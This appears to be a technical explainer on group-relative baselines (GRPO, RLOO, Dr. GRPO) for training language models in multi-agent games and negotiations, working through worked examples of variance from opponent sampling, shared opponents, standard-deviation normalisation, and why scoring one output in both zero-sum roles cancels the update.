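# Group-relative baselines when co-players and opponents change: multi-agent reinforcement learning of language models

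## How a group baseline works and what other learners change

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training language models. The model answers one prompt several times, a checker scores each answer, and the training step makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematics problems, where the score depends only on the model's answer. Researchers have since applied it to games, negotiations and teams of models, where the score also depends on what another agent did. A model can then play well and still lose to a strong opponent, so its distance from the group average no longer measures only the quality of its play.

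Some of the method survives this move intact and some does not. Telling which is which takes a little algebra.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

In reinforcement learning a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model: given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A reward $R(y)$ scores the response, and one sampled response together with its reward is a rollout. Training should raise the expected reward. The difficulty is that a checker that returns "right" or "wrong" has no slope to follow. The probabilities do have one, and the expected reward depends on $\theta$ only through them:

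$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. The right-hand side is the policy gradient, which we can estimate by sampling. The estimator REINFORCE samples a response, computes the parameter change that would make that response more likely, multiplies the change by the reward, and takes a small step. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole response as a single action in this way, because a language model usually receives its reward only when the response is complete.

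The estimate is noisy. Suppose a poor response earns 100 and a good one 101. Every sampled response then gets a hard push upwards, and the preference for the good one shows up only as a small difference between large pushes, after many samples. Subtracting 100 from both rewards leaves 0 and 1, which is far easier to learn from. The number subtracted is the baseline, and what remains is the advantage. For any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response, the subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone:

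$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$
$$= b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities sum to one for any parameters, so the sum cannot change. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives the same proof token by token. A baseline may depend on the prompt or on which opponent the training program drew before play began, but it cannot depend on the agent's own action, or therefore on the opponent's reply to that action, unless a further correction is added.

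Ahmadian and colleagues describe a simple baseline, the running average of all rewards seen so far in training. PPO, the method that GRPO adapts, uses a critic, a learned model that predicts the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons to avoid a critic. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory, and it is hard to train when only the last token of a response receives a reward. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments drew 64 responses per question.

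### Three formulas and one group of four

Let a group contain $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Three versions of the advantage are in common use:

$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma} \qquad \text{mean-only: } R_i - \mu \qquad \text{RLOO: } R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) uses the average reward of the other rollouts in the group as each rollout's baseline. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and also removes GRPO's division by response length.

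The group mean $\mu$ includes $R_i$, so it depends on the agent's own action, but this dependence is harmless. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving a rollout's own reward out of its baseline restores independence and makes the estimate exactly unbiased. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives a short proof that the mean-only advantage is the leave-one-out (RLOO) advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, a constant factor that only rescales the learning rate.

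If a model attempts one problem four times and succeeds once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. These average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Rollout | GRPO | Mean-only | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The success (reward 1) | +1.73 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| Each failure (reward 0) | −0.58 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

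Each entry in the mean-only column is three quarters of the corresponding RLOO entry, which matches the proof. In all three columns, the success becomes more likely and the failures become less likely.

If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0, and so are every deviation and every advantage. (Under GRPO the fraction would be 0/0, but Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, write the formula with a small constant added to the denominator, which makes the result zero.) Four successes also give zero advantages. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that the update comes from the spread of rewards within the group, however many rollouts were wrong. Unanimous groups, in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, are common. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous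 with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with measured success rates. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra prompts and discards the unanimous groups until the batch is full. The same formula applies to games that end in a win or a loss. A player that beats a much stronger opponent one time in twenty will lose every game in about two-thirds of its groups of eight, and will learn nothing from those groups.

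Dividing by $\sigma$, unlike subtracting the mean, changes what the training optimises. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes that it gives extra weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Random outcomes make the distortion worse. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a small model to state the probability of random yes-or-no events, with a reward for assigning high probability to what then happened. With the division, the model drifted to the most extreme probabilities available, and its average calibration error was 0.239. Without it, the error was 0.002. In their explanation, all rollouts in a group share one random outcome, and rewards vary more under one outcome than the other, so dividing by $\sigma$ changes the relative weight of the two. They did not study games, but the formula implies the same distortion when all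 rollouts in a group share a randomly drawn opponent. Opponents against whom rewards vary little would get too much weight.

### What the comparison takes for granted

A group baseline assumes that the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt and face the same environment. This assumption is so natural in mathematics training that it is easy to overlook. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the environment in such training as static, with the model writing a complete answer before it receives a reward. If one answer earns 1 and another earns 0, the difference must come from the answers.

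In a more general episode, the reward is $R(y, c)$, where $c$ is everything the agent did not choose. In a mathematics problem, $c$ is the same for every rollout, so the group mean estimates the model's expected reward on that problem. When $c$ varies, two rewards may differ because of $y$, $c$ or both, and comparing rewards with the group mean does not separate the two effects.

Variation in $c$ can also come from the same model acting in another role. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) trains one model in three roles: an actor that attempts a task, a reflector that comments on an attempt, and a curator that edits a playbook for later attempts. The method compares each reflection only with other reflections on the same attempt. If it compared reflections on different attempts, each reflection's advantage would also reflect the quality of the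 attempt, according to a footnote in the paper. A mediocre reflection could then receive a high advantage because the actor's attempt was good.

### A game with two learners

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a miniature poker with three cards) and a simple negotiation game. On its turn, each player reads the state of the game, writes some reasoning and gives a move. The reward comes at the end, and the games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

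Both players are copies of the same policy, an arrangement called self-play, and a system prompt assigns each copy the role of first or second player. Self-play saves memory and provides an opponent of suitable strength throughout training, because any improvement in the learner also improves its opponent. However, the learner's environment keeps changing as its opponent does, which is usually called non-stationarity. A move that won earlier in training may lose later, even though the rules are the same.

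Self-play with one shared policy is the most common design, but there are others. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) trains two separate dialogue agents with GRPO in alternating iterations, so each agent's opponent changes whenever the other agent trains. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) has the learner play a frozen copy of itself in a 50-round game between a seeker and a hider. It replaces the copy with the preceding version of the learner before each block of 75 updates, so the opponent stays fixed within a block and then changes all at once.

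### Three problems that look like one

Multi-agent training can go wrong in at least three separate ways, and a fix for one may do nothing for another. A new baseline, often proposed because training is "high-variance and non-stationary", may therefore leave some of these problems unsolved.

Rollouts in a single group can have different co-players, meaning the other agents in the episode, whether opponents or teammates. Results in *Beyond Successful Play* suggest how much this can matter. One trained model, playing as seeker, averaged 26.9 points a match against a simple rule that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, and −11.9 against GPT-5.4, though each average covers only 20 matches. If a group had four rollouts, two against each opponent, and each scored the average for its opponent, the group mean would be 7.5. Before any division, the matches against the simple rule would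 get an advantage of +19.4 and the matches against GPT-5.4 would get −19.4, even though the model played equally well in both pairs.

Differences in opponent strength within a group do not bias the gradient of a mean-only or leave-one-out advantage. The choice of opponent does not depend on the learner's moves, so the undeserved updates cancel over many groups. They still add noise, though how much is a separate question. Giving every rollout in the group the same opponent policy would remove the difference in strength, but that policy may still make different random choices in each match.

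Another problem arises when roles have different expected rewards. In *Beyond Successful Play*, the starting model, playing itself, averaged +6.8 as seeker and −6.8 as hider. Since the same model played both roles, the gap reflects neither skill nor a variety of opponents, but a game that favours the seeker. A baseline averaged over both roles would be zero, so it would credit an average seeker with 6.8 points that came from its role. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) notes that such gaps can persist even under optimal play, as when one side has the first move, so training cannot be expected to remove them. Yuan and colleagues begin from the most direct extension of GRPO to self-play, which puts the trajectories of all players of a game into one group, and reject its shared baseline as statistically inappropriate because expected rewards differ by role.

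Here too the error is one of variance, provided the other rewards in the group come from other matches. When both seats of the same match enter the group, each player's reward depends on the other's moves, so the independence condition needs to be rechecked. Computing a separate baseline for each role is easy because the role, unlike an opponent's strength, is known before play starts. The gap between roles can vary within the same game, however. Against the simple rule, the trained model scored 26.9 as seeker and 27.2 as hider, which is practically no gap. In the run that kept replacing the frozen opponent, the gap in self-play grew from 6.8 points either side of zero to 17.

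The opponent can also change between updates, which is non-stationarity in the strict sense. This drift alone does not make a group baseline stale, though it does make a running average stale. Suppose the opponent improves abruptly and the learner's win rate falls from 80% to 40%. A running average that gives each new batch a weight of 5% will still be about 64% ten batches later, and in the meantime it will make every game look worse than it was. The trainer computes a group mean from games the learner has just played against the current opponent, so the mean is close to 40% immediately, apart from the sampling error of a small group. Ahmadian and colleagues make the same contrast for single-agent training, where the leave-one-out baseline is computed anew at each step while the running average includes the whole history.

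A group baseline stays current only if the learner keeps playing new matches. An earlier run in *Beyond Successful Play* collected 20 matches per role against a frozen copy and then performed 300 updates without collecting any more. The group means in such a run still fit the recorded matches, but the matches themselves become outdated. GRPO reweights old rollouts, within limits, by how far the learner's own probabilities have moved since it produced them, but the formula has no corresponding term for the opponent. Staleness can also arise if a training system replaces the opponent while collecting one group's games. The group then mixes games against the old and new versions, which is the same problem as mixed co-players and has the same remedy.

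A learning opponent does change the training target. Each update improves play against the current opponents, so two learners can cycle through strategies even when every baseline is up to date.

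## The variance added by drawing different opponents

Suppose a training program picks one of two opponents at random for each match, and the learner beats the weak one 90% of the time and the strong one 10% of the time. The learner wins half its matches overall, so its rewards have the same variance as they would against a single opponent of equal strength. Most of that variance comes from which opponent is drawn, whereas with a single opponent all of it comes from what happens during the match.

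### Splitting the variance

Let $o$ be the opponent drawn and $R$ the reward, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The distance of any reward from the overall average breaks into two steps:

$$R - \mathbb{E}[R] = \big(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid o]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid o] - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)$$

The first bracket is how much better or worse the match went than usual against that opponent. The second is how much easier or harder that opponent is than the average one. Squaring both sides and averaging gives the variance on the left. On the right, the cross-term vanishes, because the first bracket averages to zero against every opponent while the second stays constant. What remains is the law of total variance:

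$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_o\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid o)\big]}_{\text{play}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_o\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid o]\big)}_{\text{draw}}$$

Opponent-sampling variance is the part of the reward variance that comes from drawing different opponents. In the example, the expected rewards against the two opponents are 0.9 and 0.1, each 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so this part is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The rest comes from the uncertain outcome against a given opponent. A win-or-loss reward with win probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 against either opponent. The total variance is therefore 0.25, and opponent sampling accounts for 64% of it.

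Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, calls this fraction the luck share. Sakib's agents face randomly failing tools instead of opponents, but the algebra is the same. Sakib points out that the rest of the variance includes both skill and the interaction between the draw and the play, because one line of play may cope with a given failure and another may not.

A luck share of 64% requires opponents of very uneven strength. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play the good side in nine-player Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden wolves by discussion and voting. They tested it in 100 games against each of nine other models playing the wolves, and its win rates ranged from 72% to 96%. If a trainer drew those nine opponents equally often, the draw would explain only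 about 4% of the variance, because the learner beats all of them most of the time. The pool is less even in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), where language models compete in pairs on mathematics problems and win rates range from 10% to 60%. A trainer can estimate the luck share before changing anything by logging results separately for each opponent.

### One opponent for the whole group

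The obvious remedy is to draw one opponent per group and have every rollout in the group face it, while different groups still get different opponents. A group-relative method learns from differences between rollouts' rewards, and a shared opponent's strength cancels out of those differences. Sakib gives the general result that the variance of $R_i - R_j$ is twice the total variance under separate draws and twice the play term under a shared draw. In the example, sharing an opponent reduces this variance from 0.50 to 0.18, so reaching the same precision with separate draws would take about 2.8 times as many comparisons.

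Larger groups are a poor substitute for sharing an opponent within each group. With a leave-one-out baseline and groups of $G$ rollouts, the variance of the advantage is $\mathrm{Var}(R)\,\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{G-1}\big)$. For mixed opponents, this is 0.286 in groups of eight and 0.254 in groups of 64. It cannot fall below 0.25, because a larger group reduces the variance of the baseline but not the variance of the rollout's own return. With a shared opponent, the variance is 0.103 in groups of eight.

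The sharing has a price, which is more unanimous groups. When each rollout draws its own opponent, every match in the example has a 50% chance of a win, and a group of eight is unanimous with probability $2 \times 0.5^8$, or 0.8%. When the group shares an opponent, the probability is $0.9^8 + 0.1^8$, or 43%, whichever opponent the trainer drew. All of these groups have zero advantages. The effect shrinks quickly as the opponents get closer in strength:

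| Win rates against the two opponents | Variance from the draw | Luck share | Unanimous groups of eight, separate draws | Unanimous groups of eight, shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.16 | 64% | 0.8% | 43.0% |
| 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 16% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.01 | 4% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

Most of the training signal lost in the jump from 0.8% to 43% was spurious. A mixed group may contain four wins against the weak opponent and four losses to the strong one. Its rewards differ, so its advantages are not zero, but the opponent's identity accounts for every difference. Mixed groups in which all games against the same opponent ended the same way also come to about 43%. With separate draws, these groups produce updates that reward the learner for having met the weak opponent, whereas with a shared draw, the groups that lack a useful comparison produce no update.

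When 43% of groups are unanimous, a trainer still has to play about 1.76 groups for each one it can use. *DAPO* fills the batch by discarding the unanimous groups and drawing replacements. Under a mean-only advantage, this doesn't change the relative weight of the opponents, because the discarded groups would have added zero.

A shared opponent also makes the group mean a worse estimate of the learner's overall win rate. A formula that Sakib cites implies that eight games against one randomly drawn opponent estimate this rate about as precisely as one and a half independent games. This isn't a problem for the advantages, whose baseline should be the expected reward against that particular opponent, but it makes the group means in a training log a less reliable measure of progress.

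### Cleaner comparisons and noisier gradients

Training uses the gradient, and a less noisy reward comparison does not guarantee a less noisy gradient. Sakib constructs a counterexample in which a policy with one parameter chooses between two actions with equal probability. One action succeeds and the other fails, and the grader misreports a success as a failure 10% of the time. With groups of eight, sharing the grader's error across the group lowers the variance of reward comparisons from 0.495 to 0.450 but raises the variance of the gradient from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

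The grader's error can be treated as an opponent, drawn one time in ten, against whom every move loses. If each rollout draws its opponent separately, about two-thirds of the groups lose no reward and most of the others lose only one, so nearly every group still moves the parameter in the right direction. If the whole group shares one draw, one group in ten loses all its rewards and contributes nothing to the update. Because there is only one parameter, every successful rollout moves it in the same direction, so losing an entire group's contribution makes a large difference.

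Language models have many parameters, and different rollouts may push them in largely unrelated directions. Sakib also analyzes the extreme case, where the directions are all at right angles and sharing the grader's error lowers the gradient's variance for any group with at least two true successes and never raises it. Experiments are needed to determine which case is closer to real training.

Sakib compared shared and separate fault schedules by training Qwen3.5-2B, a model with two billion parameters, to handle customer requests in a simulated back office with thirteen tools. In one condition, each tool call had a 25% chance of failing through errors, outages, stale data or similar faults. In another, the grader marked 10% of correct results as failures. The eight rollouts of each request either shared one schedule of faults or drew separate ones, and each design ran with three random seeds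 and the same number of rollouts. Sakib measured the variance of the mean-only gradient at eight saved checkpoints. Sharing a schedule reduced the variance at every checkpoint, by 40–63% for tool faults and by 21–30% for grader errors.

The effect on learning was less clear. Under tool faults, the final success rate averaged 66.8% with shared schedules and 61.8% with separate ones, and sharing did better in all three pairs of runs, by between 1.0 and 10.2 points. But Sakib's preregistered test required the area under the learning curve to improve in every pair, and it failed because the difference in one pair was −0.002. Under grader errors, the difference in area was +0.003, with an interval from −0.029 to +0.033. Under tool faults, between 52% and 54% of the shared-schedule groups had constant rewards, against about 13% of the separate-schedule groups. The learner therefore did at least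 as well on average with far fewer usable groups, which fits the arithmetic above, though three seeds and one small model are too little evidence to be conclusive. These runs also divided advantages by the standard deviation, while the variance theory covers the mean-only form.

Tool faults can stand in for opponents, but their effect is milder. Different opponents can require different strategies to beat, so groups that face different opponents can push the model towards different strategies. This adds variance between groups, and sharing one opponent within each group makes it worse because the batch contains fewer opponents. With 24 groups of eight, as in Sakib's runs, each step includes 24 opponent draws instead of 192.

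### Which opponents, and how much to share

A shared draw reduces the variety of opponents within a batch, so variety across groups matters more. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way to provide it in simulated racing. In each training iteration, the learner faces opponents from its own past checkpoints with probability 75%, and otherwise from a league of 20 fixed policies. The paper's comparison agents trained only with each other and learned to coordinate in ways that did not carry over to new partners.

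Using a single opponent for the whole run would remove the opponent-sampling variance, but the learner might learn only about that opponent. The choice of opponent can matter a good deal. *GIFT* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on noughts and crosses, and it reached a 75% success rate with Qwen3-14B as its training opponent and 46% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* compared four ways of choosing opponents, and the one that overexposed models to very hard opponents scored lowest, at 0.861 against 0.878 for the best. Losing every game in a group would produce that pattern, but the gap is small and the comparison included runs of two and eight iterations.

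Recent work on training models to negotiate tends to give every rollout in a group the same situation. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) has the learner bargain with GPT-4.1, and the eight rollouts in a group share an item and the two sides' reservation prices (the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take). In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), the rollouts in a group share one prompt and one pair of personas. Zhang and colleagues define their groups more loosely, as continuations of "the same or comparable game condition", with fixed models as the other players. If "comparable" allows hidden roles to differ within a group, the role adds its own term to the variance, as a varying opponent would.

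Even a fixed opponent policy samples its replies at random, so some random variation remains after the group shares an opponent. A trainer who controls the opponent's random numbers can share those too. Simulation researchers call this common random numbers, and it has a well-known problem when the numbers come from a single stream, as they normally do. If one rollout makes an extra move that uses up a number, every later event in that rollout gets a different number from its counterpart in the other rollouts. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the problem in epidemic models, where one additional infection shifts the random numbers behind incubation times, recoveries and further contacts. Attaching each random number to a named event instead of a place in the stream fixes this. Sakib's schedules identify each event by the tool, the resource and how often the agent has already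 made that call, so rephrasing a request does not change the random number it gets.

Rollouts of a card game can easily share the same deal. Sharing random numbers helps less when the opponent talks, because once two rollouts diverge, the opponent is replying to different text, and the same random number may select quite different words. The gain depends on whether random numbers that favor one rollout also favor another. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) makes the same point about comparing algorithms in an economic simulation with many agents, where shared seeds reduce variance if the outcomes under a seed are positively correlated, but are no better than separate seeds if the outcomes are uncorrelated. A trainer also cannot share random numbers that it does not control, which may rule out the method for opponents behind a commercial interface.

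Zhang and colleagues changed the reward instead. When they trained on wins and losses alone, the average reward in Werewolf peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. They concluded that the final result reflects the other players' mistakes and responses as well as the learner's play. They then trained all the players on one side with rewards for identifying hidden roles and for moving votes in a useful direction, and used the win rate only for evaluation. In six-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. Because they also went from training one player to training a whole side, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from less noise. Unlike a baseline, the new reward also changes what the model is learning to do.

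### Dividing by the standard deviation reweights opponents

In standard GRPO, sharing an opponent within each group also changes how much each opponent counts in training. GRPO divides all the advantages in a mixed group by one standard deviation, whichever opponent each rollout faced. When each group has its own opponent, the advantages are instead divided by a standard deviation specific to that opponent.

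For a win-or-loss reward with win probability $p$, the mean-only update points in the direction that raises $p$, with the same weight for every opponent. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies that weight by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in large groups. The standard deviation is 0.5 for an even match-up and 0.3 for one that the learner wins 90% of the time, so the lopsided match-up gets $0.5/0.3 = 1.67$ times the weight of the even one. A match-up won 10% of the time gets the same increase. In groups of eight, the ratio falls to about 1.25 because many groups from the lopsided match-up are all wins or all losses and contribute nothing.

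Weighting opponents unequally can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose a learner meets a weak opponent and an evenly matched one equally often, and a change in strategy would raise its win rate against the weak opponent by 4 points but lower it against the other by 4.5. The change would lower its overall win rate. But if the weak opponent has a weight of only 1.25 and the other a weight of 1, the 4-point gain counts as 5 points, and training favours the change.

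The best evidence that such distortions matter in practice comes from forecasting. In a synthetic experiment by Bereket and Leskovec, dividing by the standard deviation drove a model to the most extreme forecasts available. The experiment used 10,000 questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own hidden event rate.

The forecasts kept moving because each reward was divided by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose the event happens 70% of the time, the model forecasts values close to 0.7, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Raising the forecast slightly increases the reward by $1/0.7$ per unit when the event happens and lowers it by $1/0.3$ when it does not. Weighted by 70% and 30%, these changes cancel, so without the division the forecast would stay at 0.7. But all forecasts in a group face the same outcome, so the spread of their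 rewards is proportional to $1/0.7$ when the event happens and to $1/0.3$ when it does not. Dividing by that spread makes the increase and the decrease equal in size, and since the event happens more often than not, raising the forecast increases the average reward after division. The same is true at 0.8 and at 0.95, so the forecast rises to the top of the scale.

Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern with a real language model. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a trait of human cells, using results from a published laboratory screen. The average calibration error was 0.292 with division by the group's standard deviation and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, which also omit this division, scored 0.038 and 0.040. Accuracy on the yes-or-no question was 67% or 68% for all four methods, so tracking only accuracy would have missed the fault.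 An overall win rate could similarly hide a distorted mix of opponents.

The same calculation applies to games scored by margin. Dividing by the group's standard deviation weights each opponent by how often it appears, almost regardless of how many points are at stake. Training could therefore favor a line of play that gains one point against a common opponent and loses ten against a rarer one.

In *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe published by Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) dropped division by the group's standard deviation for a related reason. In the stage that trains a web-search agent, another language model grades answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and does not always give the same answer the same grade. In a group of 16, a lone success gets a normalised advantage of +3.75 whether it beat the other rollouts by 1.0 or by 0.1, so a small grading error can have as much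 influence as a real solution. They ran the stage with and without the division, changing nothing else. The run without it scored higher at every matched evaluation, rising from 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions, while the normalised run rose from 49.7 to 58.7. This is only one pair of runs, but the direction of the difference agrees with the theory. When the true differences within a group are small, the division amplifies noise from an opponent's luck as well as from an inconsistent grader.

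Some rescaling is reasonable. *Learning to Negotiate* keeps the division to emphasize relative quality within each negotiation over the absolute size of the rewards. If one item is worth ten dollars and another ten thousand, the expensive item would dominate training on raw rewards. But a trainer can prevent this by dividing by a quantity fixed before play begins, such as the gap between the two reservation prices. Because this divisor doesn't depend on how the learner's rewards vary, each negotiation's weight is explicit and stays constant as the policy changes.

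### What a baseline may know about the opponent

An opponent-conditioned baseline can also remove the variance caused by differences in opponent strength, while letting rollouts in a group face different opponents. One such baseline is the learner's average reward against each rollout's opponent. In the example, subtracting 0.9 from results against the weak opponent and 0.1 from results against the strong one leaves a variance of 0.09, the same as when the group shares an opponent. This raises the question of how much information about the opponent a baseline can use before it biases the gradient.

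The dividing line is the moment at which the learner acts. Let $h$ be everything settled before the learner chooses action $a$, including the opponent's identity and its earlier moves. For any fixed $h$ the baseline $b(h)$ is a constant, and the usual proof that a constant drops out still applies. Now let $b$ depend on $c$, the opponent's reaction to $a$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\big] = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\; \mathbb{E}[b(c) \mid a, h] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[b(c) \mid h]$$

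Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged only if the learner cannot influence the average baseline. Otherwise, the subtraction removes the part of the true gradient that comes from getting better reactions from the other players.

A small negotiation shows how severe this problem can be. The learner makes a firm offer half the time and a soft offer the other half. The opponent accepts 20% of firm offers and 80% of soft ones. The learner earns 10 from an accepted firm offer, 5 from an accepted soft offer, and nothing from a rejection. Firm offers therefore earn 2 on average and soft offers earn 4, so the learner should make more soft offers.

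Suppose the trainer computes one baseline for accepted offers and another for rejected ones. Of every ten offers, opponents accept one firm offer and four soft ones, so the average reward is $(10 + 4 \times 5)/5 = 6$ after acceptance and 0 after rejection.

| Offer | Expected reward | Average advantage, overall baseline of 3 | Average advantage, baseline set by the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 2 | −1 | +0.8 |
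| Soft | 4 | +1 | −0.8 |

The signs have switched: an accepted firm offer is now 4 above the average accepted offer, and an accepted soft offer is 1 below it. Rejections no longer count against either offer, so the baseline has removed the soft offer's main advantage, which is that the opponent accepts it more often. Training would now teach the learner to make the worse offer, and more matches would not average out the bias.

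The baseline can safely use information that the learner never sees. In Kuhn poker, it can use the opponent's hidden card, because the cards are dealt before any bet and the learner's choice cannot change them. It can also use a move that the opponent makes at the same time as the learner, as in rock-paper-scissors, provided the two choose independently given what has already happened. Counterfactual baselines such as COMA's, which condition on the other players' actions, depend on this independence.

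In a game with several turns, the information a baseline may use depends on which action it is for. The opponent's second move comes before the learner's third move but is a reaction to the learner's first, so a baseline can use it for the third move but not for the first. A method that calculates a separate advantage for each turn can therefore use the moves up to that turn. Basic GRPO gives the entire episode one advantage, so its baseline can use only what was settled before the learner's first move: the opponent's identity, the deal, the shared random numbers, or an opening move by the opponent.

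Sakib proves that the leave-one-out estimate remains unbiased when a group shares its random draws, and that the mean-only estimate keeps its usual factor of $(G-1)/G$. The proof requires that the distribution of draws not depend on the learner's parameters, which is true for a frozen opponent. If the opponent is a live copy of the learner, the method estimates the gradient with the copy held fixed.

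The same rule applies to choosing which rollouts to compare or discard. Comparing only the negotiations that ended in a deal has the same effect as basing the baseline on the reaction, including the reversal of signs. Chang and colleagues remove coding rollouts that failed because of the infrastructure before they compute the group's advantages. This is safe when a machine fails to start, but they also remove rollouts in which the program that checks the answer times out. Slow code written by the agent could conceivably cause some of these timeouts, and removing those rollouts would leave the agent's mistake unpenalized.

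## Putting both sides of a zero-sum game in one group

The two players' rewards in a zero-sum game are opposites, so a group containing both has a mean of exactly zero, however well the model plays. The model still learns if each player wrote its own text, but subtracting the group mean no longer reduces the noise in the updates. If the same text receives both rewards, they cancel and the model learns nothing from them.

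### One output scored in both roles

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the update is zero when one output fills both roles. Each game is a table of payoffs, $A$. One player chooses row $i$ and the other chooses column $j$; the row player receives $A_{ij}$ and the column player receives $-A_{ij}$. Either player may randomise by assigning a probability to each choice, and this list of probabilities is called a mixed strategy. The model reads the table and writes mixed strategies for both players in a single output.

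Suppose a trainer scores each output once as the row player, with reward $r$, and once as the column player, with reward $-r$, and puts all the scores in one group. For example, if two outputs have row rewards of 7 and −1, the group contains 7, −7, −1 and 1. Its mean is 0, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(49+49+1+1)/4} = 5$.

| Output | Role | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | Row | 7 | +1.4 |
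| $y_1$ | Column | −7 | −1.4 |
| $y_2$ | Row | −1 | −0.2 |
| $y_2$ | Column | 1 | +0.2 |

Since both roles share the same output, their advantages multiply the same parameter change:

$$\frac{r_k}{\sigma}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k) + \frac{-r_k}{\sigma}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k) = 0$$

The training step pushes $y_1$ up by 1.4 and down by 1.4, and does the same to $y_2$ with 0.2. This happens in every group and not just on average, so neither larger groups nor longer training would help. (If every reward is zero, the standard deviation is zero too, but then there was nothing to learn from in the first place.)

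The rewards alone help explain this result. Every output earns $r - r = 0$ in total, so no output has a higher total reward than any other. An output can raise its row score by proposing a foolish column strategy, but this lowers its column score by the same amount.

Nie and colleagues limit the theorem to this case, which they call role-merged GRPO. The theorem omits the KL term, a penalty that many trainers add to keep the model close to a reference version. That penalty can still move the parameters, so a training log could show normal-looking gradients while the model learns nothing about the game. They also exclude self-play with separate copies of the policy and groups that treat the two roles asymmetrically. Giving each role its own group would not be enough to fix the problem. In the example, the row rewards have a mean of 3 and deviations of +4 and −4, while the column rewards have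 a mean of −3 and deviations of −4 and +4. Each output's two advantages still cancel because both roles share the output, and changing the baseline does not alter that.

*Best Response Shaping* (2024) gives an earlier version of this result, which holds on average. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy that plays itself has an expected return of zero whatever its parameters are, so the gradient of that return, taken through both players' moves, is also zero. Self-play avoids this by giving each player its own objective. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on computer-generated zero-sum games. It treats each seat in turn as the learner, holds the opponent's actions fixed when calculating the learner's gradient, and then adds the two seats' gradients.

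### Each player writes its own moves

In most self-play training, the first player's moves $y$ and the second player's moves $z$ are different texts, written in response to different prompts. If the first player earns $R$, one match contributes

$$R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) - R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)$$

These terms generally do not cancel. The update makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, as it should.

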